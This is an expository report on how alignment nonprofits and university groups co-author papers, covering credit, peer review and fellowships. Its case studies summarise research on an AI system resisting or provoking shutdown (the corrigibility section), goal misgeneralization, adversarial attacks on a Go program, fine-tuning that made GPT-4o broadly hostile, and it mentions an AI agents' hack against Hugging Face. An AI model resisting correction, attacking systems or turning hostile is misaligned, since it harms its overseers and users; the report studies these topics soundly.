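# Co-authorship between independent alignment organizations and university research groups

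## Independent alignment organizations, university groups and the forms of joint work

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. A system that scores well can still behave badly in situations the measure did not cover. Some alignment researchers look for better training methods, while others inspect what a trained system computes or test it for dangerous behavior.

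Much alignment research comes from small nonprofits, several of them in Berkeley, California. These nonprofits are outside the university system, where most scientists build their reputations, but they often publish with university researchers. The ties range from co-authoring a single paper to working in both settings throughout a career.

### The organizations

An independent alignment organization is a nonprofit outside any university, company or government whose main work is technical alignment research. A university group is a laboratory, center or supervisor's team inside a university. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other academics started at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, is a university group because its researchers hold university posts and its students take university degrees. CHAI's *Our People*, for instance,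 lists Anca Dragan as an associate professor at Berkeley and the founder of a laboratory there. The two types can share a funder, so the source of their money does not distinguish them. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended CHAI's starting grant of about $5.6 million over five years. It also recommended about $2.1 million for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2019 and gave the institute a further $7.7 million in 2020.

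Company teams, such as the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, can study models that outsiders cannot access, but their employer decides what they may publish. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute answers to ministers. Independent organizations have neither constraint, but they also own no frontier model and have no public authority.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the nonprofits. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 under another name, and it became known for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealized reasoning and decision-making. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on the theory of training AI systems to behave honestly. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, began as ARC's evaluation team and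 became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, first worked on adversarial training and interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) and now concentrates on assessing and reducing threats from AI systems. FAR.AI works on a wide range of topics. Its list, *All Publications*, includes a study of whether language models try to persuade people unprompted and a catalogue of 16 technical problems in managing the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in San Francisco in 2022, does research and advocacy and supports other researchers. Truthful AI, a Berkeley group led by Owain Evans, studies deception and unexpected effects of training in language models. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how structure forms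 in a network during training.

Some of these organizations fit the definition better than others. MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2023, so it is included here for its earlier research. The Center for AI Safety spends much of its effort on work other than papers.

### The forms a tie can take

The most visible tie is the joint paper, which lists at least one independent alignment organization and at least one university on its title page. Joint papers can include many institutions. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists FAR.AI, METR and the fellowship program MATS alongside MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University, as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The version that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025 also lists Timaeus and the University of Melbourne. Two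 institutions may appear together on such a paper even though their members hardly spoke.

Many collaborations involve no university. In August 2026, two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist published a joint report on a hack that OpenAI's agents had carried out against the company Hugging Face. Redwood features the report on its website, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. Because this is joint work between nonprofits, it falls outside the definition of a joint paper.

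A researcher may also work for a nonprofit and a university at once. Similarly, a doctoral student may take leave to work at a nonprofit and still name the university on papers. Outsiders can struggle to tell these arrangements apart, as Lawrence Chan's public profiles show. His MATS profile describes him as working at METR since January 2023, after a period at Redwood, while also doing a doctorate at Berkeley under Dragan and Russell. His METR profile puts the doctorate in the past tense and places it at CHAI. His FAR.AI profile describes him as a board member in the fifth year of his doctorate. His later forum profile, under the name LawrenceC, lists METR, Redwood and Berkeley all as former affiliations. Anyone coding his papers by institution would have to decide which profile to rely on for each period.

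In a fellowship program, a nonprofit pairs junior researchers with mentors from other institutions for a fixed period. MATS is the best-known example. Redwood ran a related program in which its own staff mentored the participants. Its announcement, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, offered outside participants pay, training and contact with other interpretability researchers.

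Some ties between independent organizations and university groups do not appear in author lists. The Center for AI Safety runs a computing cluster that other safety researchers use. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, handles hiring and purchases for university groups that would otherwise have to wait for their own administrations. Such help may be mentioned in a paper's acknowledgments or not at all.

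University groups and alignment nonprofits each have resources the other lacks. Professors have experience supervising research and getting papers through review, and they have students who need thesis topics. They also lend a paper the name of an institution that readers recognize. Nonprofits can pay people quickly, employ engineers, and let researchers work full-time on one problem without teaching. In return, they often want more people to do the research. According to the REMIX announcement, Redwood had a variety of findings about one behavior of one small model, did not know how far they applied elsewhere, and hoped the participants would produce many more studies of the kind.

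### Authorship, peer review and citation

By convention, the first author on a machine learning paper usually did the largest share of the work, the last is usually the senior person who supervised it, and the names between are listed roughly from most to least involved. An asterisk marks equal contribution. For example, Conmy, an interpretability researcher discussed below, lists on his website a paper with three joint first authors out of five, marked this way. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists commonly list authors alphabetically, so the position of a name on a theory paper may not indicate that person's role.

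Authors choose which institutions to list under their names. Most list the place where they did the work, but some who change jobs before publication list their new employer. The published version of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has a footnote marking work done before an author moved to Anthropic.

Most machine learning research appears at conferences, and the leading ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline. The organizers assign it to several reviewers, who officially do not know who wrote it, and to an area chair who oversees them. Each reviewer comments on the paper and scores it. The authors then have a short time to reply, run extra experiments or revise the text, after which the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. The area chair recommends a decision, and the program chairs make it final. Most accepted papers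 become posters, and a few also get a talk. Conferences also hold workshops, which are smaller meetings with lighter review, and authors often present a paper at a workshop before submitting it to the main track. Many authors also post a preprint, an unreviewed public copy, so a paper may be widely read long before any conference accepts it.

A citation is an entry in a later paper's reference list. Databases count each entry equally, whether the later authors built on the work, compared their results with it or criticized it.

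### Reading one title page

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model favors "Mary". The researchers traced this preference to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, and sorted them into seven classes by function. When they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name, but the explanation failed the hardest of their completeness tests.

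The title page lists five names in order: Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt. All five list Redwood Research as an affiliation, but only Steinhardt also lists UC Berkeley. He gives a Berkeley e-mail address, and the other four give Redwood ones. By the usual conventions, this means that Wang did the most work, Steinhardt supervised, and this is a Redwood paper with a Berkeley professor in the senior position. It counts as a joint paper because of Steinhardt's second affiliation.

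Other records complicate that reading, because they show that universities had trained two of the first three authors. Variengien states on his website that he was an intern at Redwood from August 2022 to February 2023. He had just finished the second year of a master's program run by EPFL in Lausanne and ENS de Lyon, and had yet to write his thesis. Conmy had come to Redwood from an undergraduate degree in mathematics at Cambridge. In *Circuit Discovery*, Yao and Prakash (2024) describe Wang as a Harvard freshman who did the work at Redwood. If that was up to date in October 2024, he was first author of the paper before he started university. The title page lists none of these four universities, and under the usual convention it should not.

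It is just as unclear who supervised the project. Yao and Prakash identify Shlegeris as Redwood's chief technology officer, so the paper has two senior people at the end of its author list. Either could have directed the project day to day, or they could have divided the job. The main text does not list individual contributions. The acknowledgments thank eleven people, including Chan, for feedback, but give no institutions or further details. At least one person outside the author list also helped to answer the reviewers.

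The submitted draft defined the task as completing the sentence with the right name, but it mainly measured whether the model scored the right name above the wrong one. GPT-2 small ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time, yet gives it an average probability of only 49%. A critical reviewer noticed the mismatch, the program chairs asked for a franker account of the limitations, and the authors toned down several claims. The anonymous reviewers therefore helped shape the final text, though they don't appear on the title page either.

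*Interpretability in the Wild* exists in more than one version. An earlier version appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, before ICLR accepted the paper as a poster for its 2023 conference. The abstract on the ICLR page gives the number of attention heads as 28, while the preprint gives it as 26. Variengien recommends the preprint as the up-to-date version.

Berkeley's share of this paper depends on how credit is counted. If every listed institution gets full credit, Redwood and Berkeley get one paper each. If each author gets a fifth of the credit and Steinhardt's fifth is split between his two employers, Redwood gets 0.9 of a paper and Berkeley 0.1. Readers in the field seem to have associated the paper more with Redwood. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, introduces it as a paper from Redwood Research and has the first three authors explain it, though he is one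 of the eleven people in the acknowledgments and knew where the work had happened. Yao and Prakash, however, mention only Steinhardt's Berkeley post. Formal citations omit the institutions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which borrows the task to study where GPT-2 small goes wrong, credits it to "Wang et al." and mentions neither Redwood nor Berkeley.

### Three questions and the trouble with comparing papers

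The rest of this report examines whether these ties raised conference acceptance rates and citation counts for independent organizations' papers, whether they moved credit for the work toward universities, and whether they determined which nonprofit research agendas gained academic legitimacy. A research agenda is a set of related problems and methods that an organization pursues over several papers. It has academic legitimacy when peer-reviewed venues accept papers on it and university researchers with no tie to its originators work on it.

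Comparing independent organizations' papers that have a university co-author with those that don't is a misleading way to answer the first question, because co-authors aren't assigned at random. Professors choose projects that look promising, students choose projects that could become thesis chapters, and nonprofits seek academic partners for the work they most want to publish. Any difference between the two groups that results from these choices, rather than from what the co-authors contribute, is a selection effect.

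Suppose there are 200 projects, half strong and half weak, and conferences accept 50% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones, regardless of who writes them. University researchers join 80 of the strong projects and 20 of the weak ones. Conferences then accept 42 of the 100 joint papers (40 strong, 2 weak) and 18 of the 100 others (10 strong, 8 weak). The joint papers are accepted more than twice as often only because university researchers joined more of the strong projects.

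In symbols, let $J=1$ for a joint paper and $J=0$ for any other. Let $Y_1$ be a paper's outcome with a university co-author and $Y_0$ its outcome without one. Then

$$E[Y_1\mid J=1]-E[Y_0\mid J=0]=E[Y_1-Y_0\mid J=1]+\big(E[Y_0\mid J=1]-E[Y_0\mid J=0]\big)$$

The left side is the measurable gap. The first term on the right is the true effect of the university co-authors on the papers they joined, and the bracket is the selection effect. Separating the two requires $E[Y_0\mid J=1]$, the average outcome the joint papers would have had without the university co-authors, which nobody observes. The selection effect can also be negative, for example if professors tend to join projects in difficulty.

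Independent organizations publish much of their research on websites and forums and never submit it to a conference. Acceptance rates cover only submitted papers, so comparing them also leaves out any effect a university co-author may have on whether a team submits.

Sorting papers by whether they list a university is also unreliable. If Steinhardt had listed only Redwood as his affiliation, *Interpretability in the Wild* would count as a paper without a university, even though the same five people had done the same work. Comparing the two groups therefore partly compares how researchers list their affiliations, which affects conclusions about credit as much as those about acceptance. For research agendas, it is hard to tell which came first. University researchers may make an agenda respectable by joining it, or they may join agendas that already look like ordinary machine learning, and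 a list of joint papers would look much the same either way.

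## Joint papers with Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford, MIT and other universities

University researchers' roles in the best-known papers linking nonprofits to universities ranged from inventing the main algorithm to commenting on others' work. Contribution statements, acknowledgments and earlier versions of the papers record some of these roles.

### Berkeley and MIT

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The first author is Tony Wang of MIT, not the Kevin Wang who led the Redwood paper on GPT-2 small.

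A Go program normally improves by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see the network's weights. When planning ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network rather than its own. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough.

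The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A second round of training produced an adversary that exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judge to be much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. It wins by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo and is not good at Go in general, since human amateurs can beat it easily.

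The paper appeared at ICML 2023 with eleven authors. Wang is listed first and marked as an equal contributor with Adam Gleave, who lists both Berkeley and FAR.AI as affiliations. Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell, both of Berkeley, are listed last. This order is usually read to mean that Wang, an MIT researcher, led the work under the two Berkeley professors, and that FAR.AI supplied people in the middle of the list.

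The statement of each author's contributions at the end of the paper only partly fits that reading. Wang invented the main search method and ran many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project and wrote the core of the text. Tom Tseng, Nora Belrose and Joseph Miller list only FAR.AI. Tseng and Belrose programmed and ran much of the testing, and Miller built the website. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who lists FAR.AI together with McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, studied the adversary's games, learned its strategy, and used it by hand to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. At Berkeley, Michael Dennis inspired the project by devising a board position that confuses KataGo, and Yawen Duan ran some of the first experiments. Levine and Russell "provided guidance and general feedback".

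Gleave's role as project manager is therefore closer than Russell's to what last place in the author list usually implies. But contribution statements are brief, and a professor's guidance can save a team months of wasted work even if the statement gives it only a phrase. The other university co-authors did essential work, with the method coming from MIT and the starting point from Berkeley. The general approach also came from a 2020 ICLR paper on simulated robots, which Gleave had written with Dennis, Levine, Russell and two others. In this case, a nonprofit took up research that its Berkeley co-authors had already begun.

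If each author gets an equal share, as in the count for the Redwood paper, Berkeley gets 41% of the credit, FAR.AI 36% and MIT 9%. MIT then gets half as much credit for Wang's invention of the method as Berkeley gets for the advice of two professors.

After the preprint came out in November 2022, and before any conference published the paper, KataGo's developers changed their training so that 0.08% of practice games began in the middle of the ring attack. The attack became steadily less successful, and it won none of 50 games against one later network running a light search. The researchers then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move. David Wu, KataGo's creator, independently confirmed both the passing trick and the ring attack. His confirmation and the developers' experience with the attack gave skeptical readers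 better reasons to believe the result than the paper's Berkeley and MIT affiliations did.

### Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon

The Redwood paper explained one small behavior by tracing it to particular components of a network. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) start instead with a whole concept, such as honesty. They give a language model many texts that involve the concept to different degrees and record the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They then use a simple linear model to find the direction in which this activity shifts as the concept becomes more or less present. Researchers can measure activity along that direction to monitor the model, or push activity along it to change the model's behavior. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the approach raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage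 points over the model's unaided score, without using any labeled examples.

This October 2023 preprint has 21 authors from seven universities and two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and EleutherAI, which builds and studies open language models. Andy Zou, the first author, lists both the Center and Carnegie Mellon and gives a Carnegie Mellon e-mail address. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, lists only the Center. The four authors before him include professors Dawn Song of Berkeley and Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon. Hendrycks is last, the senior position, which the academics Steinhardt and Russell held on the Redwood and Go papers.

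The five authors after Zou are marked as equal contributors. Three of them list only a university affiliation: James Campbell (Cornell), Phillip Guo (Maryland) and Richard Ren (Pennsylvania). Junior researchers apparently did much of the university work on this paper, which a count of professors would leave out.

The professors' role is harder to establish. The table of contents has no section on author contributions, and the title page doesn't show whether Kolter and Fredrikson supervised Zou closely or only read a late draft. Zou's own affiliation with Carnegie Mellon makes some supervision likely.

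The choice of counting method matters more here than for the Go paper. Full credit adds one paper to the Center's total and one to each of the seven universities' totals. Equal shares give the Center 43% and the universities 52% together, including about 12% each for Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, even though the Center appears to have led the project, judging by the first and last positions in the author list.

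Zou and colleagues also criticize research on circuits, the small groups of connected components in a network that carry out a task, and cite the Redwood paper as an example. They object that such research takes a great deal of manual effort and is unlikely to explain a whole network even in principle. They also point to evidence that networks keep working after researchers remove parts of them, which they consider hard to reconcile with an explanation purely in terms of circuits. Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, was the senior author of the circuit paper, and Song, another Berkeley professor, co-authored the paper that criticizes the approach. Berkeley professors therefore joined these projects as individuals, and the university as an institution did not favor either agenda.

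The idea of steering a model through its internal activity also predates this group's work. Zou and colleagues credit a related method to Turner and others, who developed it in a series of blog posts before writing a paper. Zou and colleagues say that their work differs by combining reading with control and by adding ways to tune a model's representations. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) adopts both their term, "representation engineering", and their division into reading and control.

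### Cambridge

The first version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which researchers often cite as a Cambridge paper, listed no university. That version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, May 2021), reported experiments on agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward in simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right end, then moved the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

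The agent kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal, whereas in an ordinary failure a system stops working in unfamiliar conditions. In the paper's terms, the designers rewarded $R$, the agent behaved as if it were pursuing some other $R'$, and the training levels gave no way to distinguish the two. Koch and colleagues tested this explanation by placing the coin at a random location in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of training levels. The more often they did this, the less often the agent ran past the coin after training.

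Other experiments distinguished between different kinds of mistaken goal. One agent had learned to collect a yellow gem. Given a choice between a red gem and a yellow star, it went for the star. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to gather all of them, including ones it didn't need.

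The 2021 version lists Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey with personal e-mail addresses and no institutions. The five had no common employer, and in the acknowledgments they thank the organizers of AI Safety Camp, a nonprofit program that forms small research teams, for bringing them together. They name the camp and MIRI as funders and thank Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger for guidance. Hubinger had coined the term "objective robustness" in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and one of the maze experiments follows a proposal from another of his posts. The keys and chests came from a forum post by Matthew Barnett. The vocabulary, several experimental designs and the funding therefore came from the alignment community outside universities.

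The paper's author list then changed several times. An entry on ICML's website under the original title, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, names only Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey. The paper appeared in the main conference proceedings the following year as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). That version moves Langosco ahead of Koch, drops Le, and adds David Krueger of Cambridge in last place. The final preprint adds a sixth author, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Its listed affiliations are Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh and DeepMind, with no nonprofit.

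The text changed less than the title page, as both abstracts claim the first explicit demonstrations of the failure and distinguish it from a loss of ability. The 2022 abstract replaces "objective robustness" with "goal misgeneralization" and immediately illustrates the idea with an agent that avoids obstacles competently but goes to the wrong place. A reader who had never visited the forum could follow it. Later research has kept the new name. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, looks for training methods that avoid the problem.

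*Goal Misgeneralization* is not a joint paper by the definition used here, because its title page lists no independent alignment organization. A count based on title pages would record it as a Cambridge paper with help from DeepMind. The omission breaks no rule, because funders are not normally listed as affiliations and a camp that introduces collaborators is not their employer. But institutional counts can therefore credit universities for work that nonprofits initiated, even when every author reports affiliations honestly.

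Krueger joined the paper between its first preprint and its main-track publication at ICML, but the dates don't show whether his arrival got it accepted. The authors also had those months to revise the text and find a better name. Langosco's own move to Cambridge would explain why a Cambridge supervisor appears on the paper, and the 2021 version already discusses Krueger's work on training across varied environments as a possible remedy.

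### Oxford

The tie between MIRI and Oxford is older than the others and shows more clearly in the content of a paper. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an AI system that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. A system that pursues any goal has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone changes or stops it. They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. Any machines it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should do its normal work.

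The agent takes an action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ that includes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and takes a second action $a_2$. It maximizes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The obvious design uses one utility function, $U_N$, for normal work and switches to another, $U_S$, for safe shutdown after a press. The agent gains by keeping people from the button if shutting down scores too low, and by provoking them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose, if shutting down scores too high.

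Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford co-author, had proposed a remedy called utility indifference. It adds a correction $f$ that makes the two cases equally attractive. In the form that Soares and colleagues analyze,

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid o\notin \text{Press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid o\in \text{Press};a_1]$$

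With this $f$, the agent expects the same utility, $E[U_N\mid o\notin \text{Press};a_1]$, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

The correction has two bad side effects. The agent won't give up any value to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands either, so it fails the fourth requirement. It also plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent values a coin landing heads at 10 and tails at 0. If it only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the formula gives an expected value of 10, so the agent builds the arm. In a more serious setting, the same reasoning could lead it to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best. Soares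 and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the problem with successor machines but still makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs. They conclude that no known design meets all five requirements.

The university contribution here is therefore a specific idea, and much of the paper tests that idea and shows where it falls short. Armstrong had developed it in his own paper for a workshop at the same conference, so readers can separate his contribution from what the four wrote together, which is possible with few joint papers. The title page does not credit individual authors with finding particular flaws.

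*Corrigibility* lists the three MIRI researchers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in one block, followed by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in another. The institute's publications page instead puts Armstrong third and Yudkowsky last. Under the machine learning convention that the senior author comes last, Armstrong would be senior on the paper and Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, would be senior on the Oxford website. The title page probably just groups authors by employer, and the order of the last two means nothing. MIRI's October announcement, *New paper* (2014), presents the paper as the work of MIRI's research team "and also" Armstrong, and a footnote to the paper names MIRI as its financial supporter. If credit is split equally among the four authors, MIRI gets three quarters and Oxford one quarter.

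The paper appeared at a workshop of the AAAI conference in January 2015, not in the main track of a leading conference. Although it had an Oxford co-author, it still went through the lighter review used for workshops, and there is no sign that the team sought more rigorous review.

MIRI next looked to Berkeley for help with the same problem. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* proposes a three-phase project involving Russell, as principal investigator, and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI. The project begins with a framework for studying corrigible agents, on the grounds that existing AI tools were inadequate. The proposal shows an intention to collaborate, but it doesn't establish that a joint paper followed. Ten years later, Hudson (2025) was working on the problem alone at the University of Toronto, in *Corrigibility Transformation*.

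### Melbourne, Toronto and other universities

Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus wrote a paper using singular learning theory with several co-authors, including the last author, Daniel Murfet, who was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. The theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how models with far more adjustable numbers than they seem to need can still learn well. One of its tools, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex a trained model effectively is. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how Hoogland and his co-authors used the coefficient to divide the training of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, into developmental stages.

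Their study also changed its name. It began as a 2024 preprint on the "developmental landscape" of learning and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 as *Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers*, the title cited in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). Like the change from "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization", the revision replaced the group's own wording, though here the new title is more technical. Melbourne contributed expertise in a branch of mathematics that few AI researchers know, which a nonprofit would struggle to hire quickly.

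*Emergent Misalignment*, from 2025, is the most prominent recent joint paper. Jan Betley of Truthful AI and his co-authors gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. Betley is the first author, and Owain Evans of Truthful AI and Berkeley is the last. Berkeley is the senior author's second affiliation, as on *Interpretability in the Wild*, but here the senior author also runs the nonprofit. Other authors list University College London, the University of Toronto and Warsaw University of Technology, so the paper would be a joint one even without Evans's Berkeley post. ICML accepted it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026 under the title *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

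### The papers side by side

The table leaves out the Timaeus study and the 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which involved many institutions, including MIT and Melbourne. It includes *Goal Misgeneralization*, which does not meet the definition, because the reason it doesn't meet it matters to any count of credit.

| Paper | Independent organization | Universities | First and last authors | Venue | University contribution on record |
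|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues | MIRI | Oxford | Soares (MIRI), Armstrong (Oxford) | AAAI workshop, 2015 | The utility indifference technique |
| *Goal Misgeneralization*, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues | None listed; AI Safety Camp and MIRI funded the first version | Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh | Langosco and Krueger (both Cambridge) | ICML 2022 | Unclear; Krueger joined after the first preprint |
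| *Interpretability in the Wild* | Redwood Research | Berkeley | Kevin Wang (Redwood), Steinhardt (Redwood and Berkeley) | ICLR 2023 | Unclear |
| *Adversarial Policies*, Wang and colleagues | FAR.AI | Berkeley, MIT, McGill | Tony Wang (MIT), Russell (Berkeley) | ICML 2023 | Search method (MIT); initial idea, early experiments and advice (Berkeley) |
| *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues | Center for AI Safety | Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford and four others | Zou (Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon), Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | Preprint, 2023 | Unclear |
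| *Emergent Misalignment* | Truthful AI | Berkeley, University College London, Toronto, Warsaw University of Technology | Betley (Truthful AI), Evans (Truthful AI and Berkeley) | ICML 2025; *Nature*, 2026 | Unclear |

Four of these six papers reached the main track of a leading conference. That fraction can't be used to estimate how often conferences accept joint papers, because people in the field know these six partly because conferences accepted them and other researchers cited them. A joint draft that was rejected and then abandoned would probably not be available to read. A fair sample would include everything that independent organizations submitted in a given period, with and without university co-authors, whether or not it was accepted.

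## Researchers who work for both, and the fellowship programs that connect them

Several of these papers grew out of working relationships that began before the nonprofit on the title page was founded. Fellowship programs introduce newcomers without such relationships to potential collaborators.

### Four careers

The Go attack built on the 2020 paper about simulated robots, which Adam Gleave wrote while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, in Stuart Russell's group at CHAI. He co-founded FAR.AI in 2022, around the end of his doctorate, and the Go paper came out that November. He had therefore been collaborating with the Berkeley professors before he moved to FAR.AI and their papers began to count as joint. If he had stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher, some of the same people might have attacked KataGo anyway, but without FAR.AI's staff, and the result would not count as a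 joint paper.

Dan Hendrycks finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, with Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt as advisers, and co-founded the Center for AI Safety the same year. As a student, he led the creation of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test for language models. Four of his co-authors on that 2020 paper (Song, Andy Zou, Mantas Mazeika and Steven Basart) also co-wrote *Representation Engineering* with him in 2023. Song's co-authorship of the later paper links the Center to Berkeley, but it also continues her work with a former student.

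Owain Evans earned a doctorate in philosophy at MIT in 2015 and then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a postdoctoral fellow and later a research scientist. TruthfulQA, the test on which Zou and colleagues later tried their method, dates from his Oxford years. He has lived in Berkeley since 2022 and founded Truthful AI there. The joint papers with Truthful AI, including *Emergent Misalignment*, came after that move. He is an affiliate of CHAI, which presumably explains the Berkeley affiliation on his papers. Unlike Steinhardt, he does not run a laboratory at Berkeley, but their Berkeley affiliations look the same in a count.

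David Krueger has stayed in the university system. He was at Cambridge when he joined the work on *Goal Misgeneralization*, which ICML published in 2022, and he moved to the University of Montreal in 2024. The link to Cambridge seems to have come through the junior researcher, Lauro Langosco, and Krueger's move came too late to affect the collaboration.

Four prominent careers can't show how often such moves lead to joint work, but they do show that a link between two institutions can continue an old friendship or a former supervision. Gleave and Hendrycks already had ties to their Berkeley co-authors, so the nonprofits they founded didn't have to seek them out. People with several affiliations also hold the wider co-authorship network together.

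### From an application to a title page

MATS introduces people who don't already know each other. It began in late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it sometimes supports mentors based at UC Berkeley but is not formally part of the university and does not give fellows student cards. A fellow in the Berkeley office therefore has no reason to list the university as an affiliation on a paper unless they also study there.

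Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory. Those who progress then apply to streams, each covering one research agenda under one or more mentors. Applicants and streams rank each other, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer. The summer 2026 program had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026).

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows, and judges the mentors partly by how much it expects their research agendas to reduce catastrophic risk. The mentors for winter 2023–24 included Andy Zou, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne. Hoogland had been a fellow under Evan Hubinger a year earlier, and later co-authored work with Murfet. The choice of mentors affects which agendas gain more researchers. That winter, 52% of the fellows' closing presentations were on interpretability,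 and MATS afterward planned to make the field less dominant in the program.

The main MATS program lasts 12 weeks. Fellows work 40 hours a week for a stipend of $1,600 a week plus housing, and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. *Applying to MATS* (2026), an account for prospective applicants, says that fellows usually settle the scope of a project with their mentor in the early weeks. They write a research plan or proposal and present a poster at the end. A research manager employed by MATS checks on their progress and can help with conference submissions.

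Three months is a short time to learn a subject, run experiments and write a paper. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 75% continue. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their earlier work without knowing their names. In 2024, the extension ran for four months from April 1. Fellows planned their work around the NeurIPS deadline on May 22 and the deadline for an ICML workshop on interpretability on May 29. Several said the extension was the only part of the program in which they produced work that outsiders could readily assess.

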